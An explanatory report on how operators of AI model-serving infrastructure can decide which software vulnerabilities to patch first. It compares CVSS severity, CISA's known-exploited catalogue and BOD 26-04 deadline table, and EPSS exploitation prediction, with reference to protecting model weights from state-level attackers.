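# Vulnerability prioritisation for AI model-serving infrastructure: exploitation-based ranking and state-level attackers

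## Model-serving systems, software vulnerabilities and attackers

Vulnerability prioritisation means choosing which known software flaws to repair first when an organisation cannot repair them all at once. A company that serves an AI model to customers faces an unusual risk, because the machines that answer requests also hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

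Many organisations now decide which vulnerabilities to fix first by evidence that attackers exploit them, rather than by how severe they look. How well this protects model weights depends on where the weights are kept, which vulnerabilities are publicly listed, and who is attacking.

### The path of a request

A customer's prompt arrives at a public gateway, a proxy that checks credentials, limits the rate of requests and passes accepted traffic inward. The gateway handles prompts and answers but does not need the model's weights. It is the only component meant to be open to the public. *Secure Deployment Considerations*, NVIDIA's guide for its model-serving software Triton, assumes this arrangement, in which Triton handles only validated requests and is never directly exposed to an untrusted network.

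The inference server sits behind the gateway, loads the model's weights and computes the answers. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how vLLM, an open-source inference server, divides this work among several processes. An API server process receives the request, turns its text into tokens (the word fragments a model works on) and loads any attached images or audio. An engine core process then schedules the work, and one worker process per GPU loads the weights and runs the calculation. A typical machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. The API server process, which parses untrusted requests, commonly runs on the same machine as the workers that hold the weights.

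An inference server's own access control leaves sensitive functions unprotected. According to vLLM's *Security*, the key that the server can require from clients covers only endpoints under four path prefixes. Outside those prefixes, clients without a key can use one endpoint to access the same model, another to pause the service and a third to change the weights. The developers recommend a proxy that admits only a short list of endpoints, and a firewall that blocks the rest. The contents of an accepted request can still expose internal systems. For example, unless the operator restricts the permitted domains, a user can supply an image URL that points to an internal service they could not contact directly.

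The cluster scheduler, often Kubernetes, decides which machines run which copies of the inference server. Customers have no contact with it, and it does not need to hold the weights. But an intruder who controls it can start a program with the inference server's permissions, including permission to fetch the weights. Large models span several machines, and vLLM leaves the traffic between them insecure by default. The PyTorch component that carries much of this traffic accepts connections from anywhere without checks. The main defence is to isolate the internal network, so a foothold anywhere inside it is far more useful to an attacker than access to the gateway.

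The inference server on each machine usually runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs but shares the host's operating system kernel. The container runtime sets up this isolation, and the GPU driver manages the GPU and moves data to it. Both run with high privileges, so a flaw in either may let an attacker who controls one container take over the host, where the weights are stored in readable form. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights are copied from main memory to GPU memory when the service starts and stay there as plaintext while it runs. Serving software stores them in large contiguous blocks, and this regular layout lets an attacker rebuild the model from a raw copy of memory.

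Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shut the host's operator out of a protected environment, narrows this exposure. Without it, the hypervisor, the host operating system or a person with physical access can read the weights in main memory and on the link to the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The same paper lists GPU memory among the places where confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted, but Jain and colleagues hold that the hardware only controls access to that memory and leaves the contents in plaintext, because decrypting the weights at every calculation would be too slow. This disagreement matters mostly when an attacker can probe the hardware, and a defender who cannot resolve it is safer assuming plaintext. Jain and colleagues also state that most inference runs without confidential computing.

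The last component is the weight store, from which the inference server fetches its copy of the weights. For Triton, this can be a local directory, Google Cloud Storage or Amazon S3, according to NVIDIA's *Model Repository*. Customers don't need access to the store, and the weights can stay encrypted there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a research design in which the weights remain encrypted until they reach a small trusted loader. A key server releases the key only after the loader's machine has proved which code it is running. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies the same principle to a whole virtual machine. In both designs the weights are decrypted on the serving side, so encrypting them in the store protects against little except theft from the store. Write access to the store is also dangerous. NVIDIA warns that if Triton accepts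 changes to its model repository while running, someone who can add a model may be able to execute code on the server.

### How a flaw becomes a public record

A vulnerability starts as an unnoticed error. Eventually someone finds it, who may be a researcher, a member of the vendor's staff or an attacker who keeps it secret. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and allows time for a fix, often 90 days. An authorised body, in many cases the vendor itself, assigns the vulnerability a public identifier called a CVE. The vendor then releases a patch with an advisory, ideally on the day the CVE record becomes public, and each operator is responsible for installing the patch.

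A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can exploit before the vendor has a fix, and usually before the public knows of it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to respond. After disclosure, the flaw becomes an n-day. A patch usually exists by then, but systems that have not installed it remain vulnerable. Some flaws become public before a patch is ready, and RAND lists attacks on these separately. For ranking, they resemble n-days because they can have an identifier to attach a score to.

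The most familiar score is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures severity. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw and a formula converts the answers into a number. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), a database entry for a vLLM flaw, shows the result: a score of 7.5 under CVSS version 3.1. The recorded answers are that an attacker can strike over the network, with low complexity, without privileges and without any action by a user, and that the harm is a high loss of availability with no loss of confidentiality or integrity. The arithmetic runs as follows:

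- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, where the four factors after the constant stand for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user action.
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, where 0.56 is the value of one high loss.
- Score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which the standard rounds up to 7.5.

The calculation does not record whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It also assigns the same value, 0.56, to a high loss of confidentiality and a high loss of availability. A flaw that lets a stranger crash an inference server and one that lets the stranger read every file on it can therefore both score 7.5, although only the second could expose the model's weights. Choosing the inputs also involves judgement. For example, the OSV entry has "Data exposure" in its title, but its score records no loss of confidentiality.

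### Why operators cannot fix everything at once

The number of CVEs published each year is growing. For 2025, Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives a total of 48,185, while Computer Weekly (2026) reported a count of 49,972 by FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams. In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). By June, it had raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026), or around 180 a day.

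Raw counts of reported vulnerabilities somewhat overstate the growth in danger. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks these reports, the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVEs in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes. Epoch AI also shows a large jump in reports around 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says can find vulnerabilities on its own. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish the cause.

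No operator runs all the software that these records describe, but handling a single request still involves a proxy, an operating system kernel, a container runtime, a GPU driver and many Python packages, each with its own stream of advisories. An inference server depends on particular versions of PyTorch, the GPU libraries and the driver, so updating one can break another or slow the service down. Careful operators therefore test the combination before it goes live, and these tests need GPUs.

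After a patch is installed, a running process keeps using the old code until someone restarts it, and a patch to the kernel or the GPU driver generally takes the whole machine out of service. In an example from vLLM, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters occupy roughly 810 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. At an assumed storage rate of 5 gigabytes per second, reading them again would take a little under three minutes, before any further start-up work. That delay is tolerable once, but if it recurs for every patch across a whole fleet, the operator must either hold expensive GPUs in reserve or serve fewer customers while each group of machines reloads. RAND treats high availability as a basic requirement of commercial model serving, which makes neither option attractive.

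### Why severity alone gives a poor order

One way to prioritise vulnerabilities is to fix the severe ones first, commonly those with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tested that rule on about 239,000 published CVEs with a CVSS score, comparing the flaws it selected with those that showed exploitation activity in the following 30 days. The rule selected about 121,000 CVEs (50.7%). Only about 6% of these showed exploitation activity, a share known as the rule's efficiency. They included 74.6% of all exploited flaws, a share known as its coverage.

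Picking 50.7% of the CVEs at random would cover about 50.7% of the exploited ones, so the severity rule does only about one and a half times as well as chance. It also requires some 114,000 repairs to flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. Within the selected half, only the scores themselves provide a ranking, and many of those are tied. Empirical Security has an interest in the comparison because it develops EPSS, a daily prediction of exploitation that competes with this rule. However, the rule's central weakness is that it marks about half of all CVEs as urgent and so does little to set priorities, which is true regardless of Empirical Security's data about attacks.

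The scores are also becoming less dependable as a common starting point. The US standards agency NIST adds severity assessments to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. It processed 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still fell behind, according to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything*. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, expects most new CVEs to arrive without NIST's assessment, so operators who wait for NIST's score may have no score to rank them by.

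### Five classes of attacker

The value of any repair also depends on who might use the flaw. RAND sorts attacks on AI companies into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, each of which sets a rough upper bound on an operation's people, time, money and access:

- OC1, amateur attempts, covers operations comparable to one person with limited security expertise who spends several days and up to $1,000, with no infrastructure or access prepared in advance.
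- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts, covers the work of one broadly capable person over several weeks with up to $10,000 and existing personal attack infrastructure.
- OC3 covers crime syndicates comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and major existing infrastructure, and also insiders, who have far less money and skill but hold real access to the organisation.
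- OC4, the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, corresponds to 100 people from varied professions working for a year with up to $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.
- OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states, corresponds to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access built up over decades.

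The classes describe operations, so the same state may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. "State-level attacker" refers roughly to these two classes. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

On RAND's scale, each class of attacker has all the capacities of the classes below it. A state-level attacker can therefore exploit an old, unpatched flaw just as a criminal can, and has little reason to use a zero-day when an n-day will work. Prompt patching removes this easier route for every class. It does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows, which has no CVE or score and so cannot be prioritised for patching.

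## The known-exploited catalogue and the deadlines built on it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists disclosed flaws with evidence that attackers already use them. CISA set up the catalogue in November 2021 through a binding operational directive (BOD), which federal civilian agencies must obey. A newer directive, BOD 26-04 of June 2026, sets each flaw's repair deadline using its KEV status and three other facts. Private companies can use the same method, although it does not account for what a machine holds.

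### How a vulnerability enters the catalogue

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue, committed the agency to publishing its conditions for listing a flaw. The three conditions are that the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and defenders have a clear action to take, such as installing the vendor's update.

The evidence condition excludes the most CVEs. CISA accepts as evidence an attack that runs malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. It also counts failed attempts, including those against honeypots, which are decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a researcher publishing working exploit code. A flaw in an inference server can therefore have a public exploit for months and stay out of the catalogue because nobody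 has reported an attack.

Software vendors, security firms, researchers and other governments supply much of the evidence of exploitation, and CISA's analysts search public reports. In May 2026 CISA opened a public form for nominating vulnerabilities. The form makes it easier to submit evidence, but someone still has to notice the attack, and an operator that keeps no logs from its GPU machines has no evidence to submit.

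VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploitation, maintains a larger list of its own. Its researcher Patrick Garrity says evidence often appears there days, months or even years before CISA lists the same flaw (Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*). VulnCheck profits from that comparison, but it is plausible that its list is often earlier, since CISA waits for its three conditions to be met and a private list can use looser criteria. Federal deadlines depend only on CISA's list, but a private operator can use either. The larger list gives earlier warning but adds to the number of urgent repairs.

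Neither list ranks its entries. A KEV entry shows that a vulnerability has been exploited, but not how common the attacks are or what an attacker gains. According to Hive Pro's *Threat Digest • CISA KEV Catalog* (2026), CISA's June 2026 additions included vulnerabilities in a Joomla website editor, the Linux kernel and LiteLLM, a gateway for requests to language models. An operator who runs both Linux and LiteLLM needs another rule to decide which to fix first.

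### SSVC and its questions

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) provides such a rule. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it and later worked with CISA on a government version. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action. Because SSVC doesn't use a formula, two analysts who reach different results can find the question they answered differently.

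CISA's earlier decision tree is based on the state of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, its technical impact, the affected system's importance to the organisation's mission, and the possible harm to the public. It leads to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Under CISA's guide, Track, the mildest, requires no action for now, though the organisation keeps watching for new information.

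BOD 26-04 uses a smaller tree with four yes-or-no variables. The coordination centre CERT/CC, part of the same Carnegie Mellon institute, gives their definitions in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*:

- **Public exposure:** whether untrusted or unauthenticated parties can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- **KEV status:** whether CISA's catalogue lists the vulnerability.
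- **Automatable exploitation:** whether attackers can reliably automate all the steps from finding a target and preparing the attack to delivering and running the exploit.
- **Technical impact:** total if the exploit gives complete control of the vulnerable software or discloses all the information on the system, and partial if it gives less.

Unlike CVSS, the last variable separates a flaw that crashes an inference server (partial impact) from one that exposes every file on it (total impact), but it is still too coarse for model weights. A flaw that exposed only the folder containing the weights would count as partial, even if they were worth more than everything else on the server, because the attacker would see only a small part of the system's information.

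Three of the variables describe the vulnerability and are the same for everyone, but public exposure depends on the machine. One CVE can therefore have two deadlines within the same company.

### The sixteen combinations

CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026, revoking two older directives. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* dates BOD 19-02 to April 2019 and BOD 22-01 to November 2021. BOD 19-02 covered internet-facing systems and ranked their flaws mainly by CVSS. BOD 22-01 gave agencies 14 days to fix KEV flaws with recent CVE numbers and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA sometimes set shorter deadlines without explaining them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote that unusual deadlines of one or seven days had always been "a little mysterious" (Federal News Network, *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest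 risk' vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The new directive keeps the catalogue but replaces the fixed deadlines with a table based on four yes-or-no variables. Their 16 combinations appear here as eight rows, each with two deadlines in calendar days.

| In KEV | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |
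| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be many months away. In the table, any flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria has a three-day deadline, as Federal News Network reported. A KEV listing alone is enough for a deadline of 14 days or less.

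The directive also applies its shortest deadline, three days, to a flaw not listed in KEV if the flaw is on an exposed machine and attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control. This rule acts on the likelihood of attacks before anyone has confirmed one, which BOD 22-01 did not do.

Taking a machine off the public internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight rows, in one case from three days to 60. The other two rows both cover KEV flaws. The deadline stays at three days for the flaw that is automatable and gives total control, and at 14 days for the one that is not automatable and does not give total control.

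### One vulnerability through the tree

A flaw in the LiteSpeed plugin for cPanel, a control panel that web-hosting companies use, shows how the tree works. The security newsletter ENKVA reports that an attacker who already has a foothold on a shared server, such as one customer's file-transfer account, can use the flaw to gain root access, the highest level of privilege, over every site on the machine. The answers are as follows:

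1. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 15 June 2026, so the answer on KEV status is yes.
2. A web-hosting server normally accepts connections from the internet, so the answer on public exposure is also yes.
3. The attacker must obtain a foothold first, which makes reliable automation unlikely. The answer is probably no.
4. Root access amounts to total control.

The result is a three-day deadline with forensic triage, and CISA did set a due date of 18 June. The doubtful third answer does not affect this result, which would be the same if the flaw were automatable. It would matter on a machine that outsiders cannot reach, where the deadline is 14 days unless the flaw is automatable, which shortens it to three.

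The flaw resembles the container escapes that threaten GPU hosts. Such a host normally sits behind the gateway, and an attacker often needs some access already to use the exploit. The operator would have 14 days to fix the flaw if it were listed in KEV, but otherwise the fix could wait until the next upgrade, even on a machine that holds the weights in readable form.

### When forensic triage applies

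Forensic triage is a quick examination of a machine to find out whether an attacker got in before it was patched. Accounts of the directive differ on which flaws require it. Tenable states that every KEV flaw giving total control requires triage, regardless of whether the machine is exposed or the exploit can be automated. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* mentions triage only in an example of a flaw that meets all four criteria.

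Under the directive's Table 1, triage applies to three combinations, all of them KEV flaws that give total control and are also exposed, automatable or both. Tenable's rule wrongly adds a fourth, the KEV flaw with total control that is neither exposed nor automatable, for which the table gives 14 days and no triage. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, by DePinto and Wang for the software company Datadog, reproduces the table, and its copy agrees with CERT/CC's version on all 16 combinations.

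Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the schedule in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of a KEV listing, an agency decides whether the flaw needs triage and assembles a team. Over the rest of the first day, it copies data that would be lost if a machine lost power, installs the patch and begins to contain any affected systems. Analysts look for signs of intrusion on the second day and complete a report by the end of the third.

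The order of these steps matters for inference servers because the restart that follows a kernel or GPU driver patch erases memory, which may hold traces of an intruder. An operator who patches first may meet the deadline but destroy the evidence. CISA also noted that patching generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. If the intruder has already copied the weights, no later repair will recover them.

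### How much work the deadlines create

CISA tested the method on the vulnerabilities of one large civilian agency, which it did not name. It counted each flaw on each machine as one instance, so a single CVE on 500 servers counted 500 times. About 1% of instances fell into the three-day tier, more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, and the rest, somewhat under 39%, had deadlines of 14 or 60 days.

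This top tier is far narrower than that of the CVSS rule, which marks half of all CVEs as urgent. One figure is a share of instances and the other a share of CVEs, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain much of it. The trial measured the amount of urgent work. It did not test the ranking's accuracy, so it does not show whether the 1% included the flaws that attackers went on to use.

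One agency's experience is also weak evidence of the burden elsewhere. An organisation with many internet-facing systems would have a larger share of urgent repairs. Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, according to CyberScoop, and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that CISA had considered what was achievable and had therefore chosen three days rather than 24 hours. Verizon's figures support Beardsley's doubts, since organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025.

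Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA was already setting short due dates before then, as with the LiteSpeed flaw in June. In late October it gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language common on web servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA must reassess the deadlines every fiscal year, so they may change.

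### Why internal machines get more time

CISA acknowledges that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers inside a network rely mostly on valid passwords and weak configurations, which patches do not fix. CISA recommends stricter settings, network segmentation and phishing-resistant login methods.

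Part of this reasoning applies well to model serving. vLLM's unprotected traffic between machines is a default setting, and no patch deadline would make an operator isolate the network that carries it. But the directive's deadlines do not depend on what an attacker would gain from a particular machine, so an internal print server and a GPU host holding weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars get the same deadline for the same kind of flaw. CISA's older SSVC tree at least included a system's importance to the organisation. An AI company that adopts the federal table would need to add back a similar factor for the machines that can read its weights.

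The definition of exposure is also hard to apply to an inference server behind a gateway. The server has no public address, so an operator could reasonably classify it as unexposed. But the gateway passes customers' prompts, images and audio to the server, and a malicious file in an accepted request can reach vulnerable code there. For an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control, classifying the server as exposed shortens the deadline from 60 days to three. The cautious choice is to treat a flaw as exposed whenever a customer's input can trigger it.

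### Where the answers come from

An agency has to determine for itself which of its machines are publicly exposed. CISA publishes the other three answers through services that include Vulnrichment, its programme for adding information to CVE records. Garrity gives a sample record in which CISA lists exploitation as "active", automation as "no" and technical impact as "total". The agency can combine these values with its own answer on exposure and look up the deadline in the table.

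Many records lack these values. The opening text of CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that the agency publishes them for every CVE, but Garrity found SSVC data for only 45.8%. The comparison calls for some caution because VulnCheck claims 90% coverage for its own competing product. The low figure may also partly reflect older CVEs, since CISA launched Vulnrichment only in 2024, but the gap still affects operators running old software.

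Missing values can make the table almost useless. If the values for automation and impact are missing for an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine, every deadline from three to 60 days remains possible. Someone must then read the advisory and judge both values, but few organisations can do that for each of the tens of thousands of new CVEs a year.

NIST adds severity scores to CVE records, along with the type of programming error and standard product names that scanning tools match against an organisation's software. It cut back this work in 2026. The federal deadlines do not use CVSS, so losing the severity scores does not affect them. Losing the product names is more serious, because a scanner that depends on them may fail to report that a vulnerable program is installed, and the operator would then not know to set a deadline for fixing it.

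Inference servers are partly protected from this loss. Databases such as OSV list affected Python packages by name and version, so an operator can check vLLM or PyTorch without relying on NIST. Vulnerability data for container runtimes, drivers and network equipment often comes from other sources, and the operator may have to follow each vendor's advisories separately.

### Whom the directive binds

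BOD 26-04 binds federal civilian agencies. It exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that another organisation runs for a civilian agency, but a contractor has to comply only if its contract says so, so CISA has told agencies to review their contracts. The directive does not bind a company that serves models only to private customers, although CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

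Cloud providers that sell to the government face a firmer requirement through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. A June notice by FedRAMP (2026) makes two sets of rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, one on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities and the other on evaluating and reporting them. FedRAMP had planned to require them from June 2027 but brought the date forward because of the directive. Providers that miss the December deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. BOD 22-01 carried no penalty for agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

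The FedRAMP rules go further than the directive on two of the four variables. Providers must assess whether a vulnerability is likely to be reachable over the internet, which FedRAMP describes as a stricter test than whether the machine is publicly exposed. FedRAMP's wording is a better fit than CISA's for a malicious prompt that passes through a gateway. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit. Applied to CISA's table, that assumption would change the deadline for an unlisted flaw on an internal machine from the next upgrade to 60 days. It also gives providers a value to use when Vulnrichment has none.

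In other respects FedRAMP is more flexible. A provider must fix KEV flaws by the directive's deadlines unless it has valid technical reasons not to. For other flaws, it can use a partial measure, such as blocking the vulnerable function, that stops attackers from reaching the flaw from the internet or automating the attack. An operator of inference servers could use such a measure to delay a driver update while it tests the update with its GPU libraries.

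### Flaws without a patch or a listing

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the directive sets no separate rule for a vulnerability that has no patch, and that the three-day deadline assumes a fix already exists. None of the four variables records whether a fix exists, so a flaw can fall into the three-day tier while the vendor is still working on one.

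Agencies have some options in that situation. Taking the machine off the internet can change its deadline, as Inside Privacy notes, and Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) advises its customers to reduce exposure before a patch arrives. Going offline may be tolerable for a public website, but for a model-serving gateway it means stopping the service, unless the operator can block only the vulnerable function.

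The same alert identifies a gap between the first attack and the KEV listing. A flaw's KEV status remains "no" until CISA lists it, even for an organisation under attack. During that gap, a flaw that gives total control but resists automation has a deadline of 14 days instead of three on an exposed machine, and the table calls for no triage. On an internal machine, it can wait for the next upgrade. According to Help Net Security, Thorsten Rosendahl of the security group Cisco Talos argues that organisations should also consider a flaw's EPSS score, because it estimates the chance of exploitation in the coming month and does not depend on a KEV listing.

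## Predicting exploitation with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for every published CVE, the probability that sensors will detect exploitation activity in the next 30 days. The KEV catalogue omits nearly all CVEs, and EPSS can rank those too. A special interest group at FIRST has guided the system since 2020. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the company generates the scores that FIRST publishes, updating them daily for the public and hourly for paying customers.

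### From a CVE record to a probability

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest public description of EPSS and covers version 3, which was released in March 2023. Its dataset contains 1,477 features, or numerical facts, about each CVE. More than 1,000 of these record only which vendor's product contains the flaw. Others cover the type of programming error, phrases in the description such as "code execution", the metric values used to calculate the CVSS score, and the CVE's age. A smaller group changes as a flaw attracts attention, including published exploit code, support in attack tools, recent mentions on Twitter and a KEV listing. A vendor with fewer than ten CVEs had no feature of its own, so the model had less information about newer software, including many inference servers.

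The model also needs labels, the outcomes it learns to predict, which are sightings of exploitation from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. These organisations run honeypots and intrusion detection systems, which mostly compare traffic with signatures, the known patterns of particular attacks. Any attempt counts as exploitation, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022 the sensors recorded 6.4 million sightings, each consisting of one CVE on one day. They involved 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published. For version 4, Empirical Security added sightings from malware and from security software on individual computers, and reported activity against about 12,000 CVEs a month.

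Version 3 predicts the labels from the features using gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a CVE, such as whether exploit code is public and whether the flaw is more than a year old, and ends in a number that raises or lowers the prediction. Training adds trees in rounds, with each new tree fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction combines the output of all of them. Jacobs and colleagues used 65 rounds, with up to 20 tests in a row in each tree. Trees can capture combinations of features, for example if public exploit code matters more for one vendor's products than for another's. The researchers also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it ranked the CVEs slightly less well.

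An EPSS score is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of CVEs with a score near 10% should show exploitation in the following 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues checked this by scoring every CVE as it stood on 1 December 2022 and comparing the scores with sightings through 30 December. The predicted and observed rates matched closely. They also reported a Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, of 0.0162, where zero is perfect. Because exploitation is rare, even giving every CVE the same score of 4%, roughly the share exploited that month, would produce a Brier score of about 0.04. The model clearly improves on that, but by less than its near-zero Brier score suggests.

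FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that the system refreshes the features each day and applies the trained model to every published CVE. A score can therefore rise overnight when someone publishes an exploit. The model itself changes only when the developers retrain it, which may be why version 3 lost a little accuracy over its two years of use.

### What the score means

A score of 0.20 means that, of 100 CVEs with that score, about 20 should show exploitation activity somewhere the sensors cover in the next 30 days. It does not mean a 20% chance of an attack on the reader's own network, because EPSS does not account for which software an organisation runs, whether attackers can reach it or what it protects.

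The location and design of the sensors also affect which attacks they detect. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a signature-based sensor cannot report an attack for which nobody has written a signature. Most sensors watch public-facing network equipment, so they are worse at detecting attacks between machines inside a network, where GPU hosts normally sit. A low score alone does not show whether attackers have little interest in a flaw or the sensors are poorly placed to detect its exploitation. Targeted attacks are especially likely to be missing from the labels.

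Known exploitation does not raise a vulnerability's EPSS score to 100%. The EPSS project's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the scores as "pre-threat intelligence", meaning that they are for use before there is evidence of attacks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), explains that when the developers included past sightings among the inputs, the model gave them too much weight and became better at identifying old exploitation than at predicting new exploitation. Version 3 still uses some evidence of past attacks, because a KEV listing is one of its features. Even so, a KEV flaw can have a modest EPSS score, and the project advises that evidence of exploitation should take precedence.

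### Coverage, efficiency and effort

To turn scores into a repair list, an operator chooses a threshold and selects every CVE at or above it. Each CVE then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was selected and whether exploitation was observed over the next 30 days. True positives were selected and had observed exploitation, false positives were selected but had none, false negatives had observed exploitation but were not selected, and true negatives are the rest.

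An invented example with 1,000 CVEs shows the calculation:

| | Exploited within 30 days | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 60 |
| Not selected | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Coverage = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.
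- Efficiency = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%.
- Effort = (true positives + false positives) ÷ all CVEs = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%.

These numbers are close to Empirical Security's result for version 4. EPSS had about the same coverage as fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more, but it cut effort more than eightfold, to 6% of CVEs, and raised efficiency to 47%. Both rules still miss about a quarter of the exploited flaws, so most of the benefit is reduced work.

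The table below shows how the three measures change with the threshold in the version 3 test from December 2022. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. Metasploit is a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits.

| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in KEV | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Exploit available in Metasploit | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
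| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | about 45% | 82% |
| Highest EPSS scores, to a fixed effort | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | about 6% | 82.1% |

Lowering the EPSS threshold from 0.36 to 0.088 roughly doubles the work and adds 14 percentage points of coverage. Doubling the work again adds only about eight more points. A small team might reasonably stop at 0.36, while an operator whose model weights could be stolen through one missed flaw has reason to go lower.

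KEV's coverage of 5.9% was limited by the catalogue's size. It was about a year old and had 866 entries, while the sensors detected attempts against almost 8,000 CVEs that month, so coverage could not have exceeded about 11% even if attackers had used every entry. The sensors' count also treats a single failed probe the same as a damaging campaign, so the figure does not show that KEV missed 94% of the serious attacks.

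These tests measure effort as a share of all published CVEs, but an operator's workload depends on which CVEs affect its software and on how many machines. The exploitation data used to score the model also come from the same sensor networks as the training labels. If the sensors never detect attacks on a certain kind of software, the test treats its flaws as unexploited and counts low scores for them as correct. Finding such an error would require evidence of exploitation from other sources.

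### Versions 1 to 5

| Version | Released | Main change | Developers' test result | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Simple formula with 16 variables | 0.300 | December 2022 |
| 2 | 2022 | Boosted trees, 1,164 features, 30-day forecast | 0.429 | December 2022 |
| 3 | 2023 | More sources of sightings, 1,477 features | 0.779 | December 2022 |
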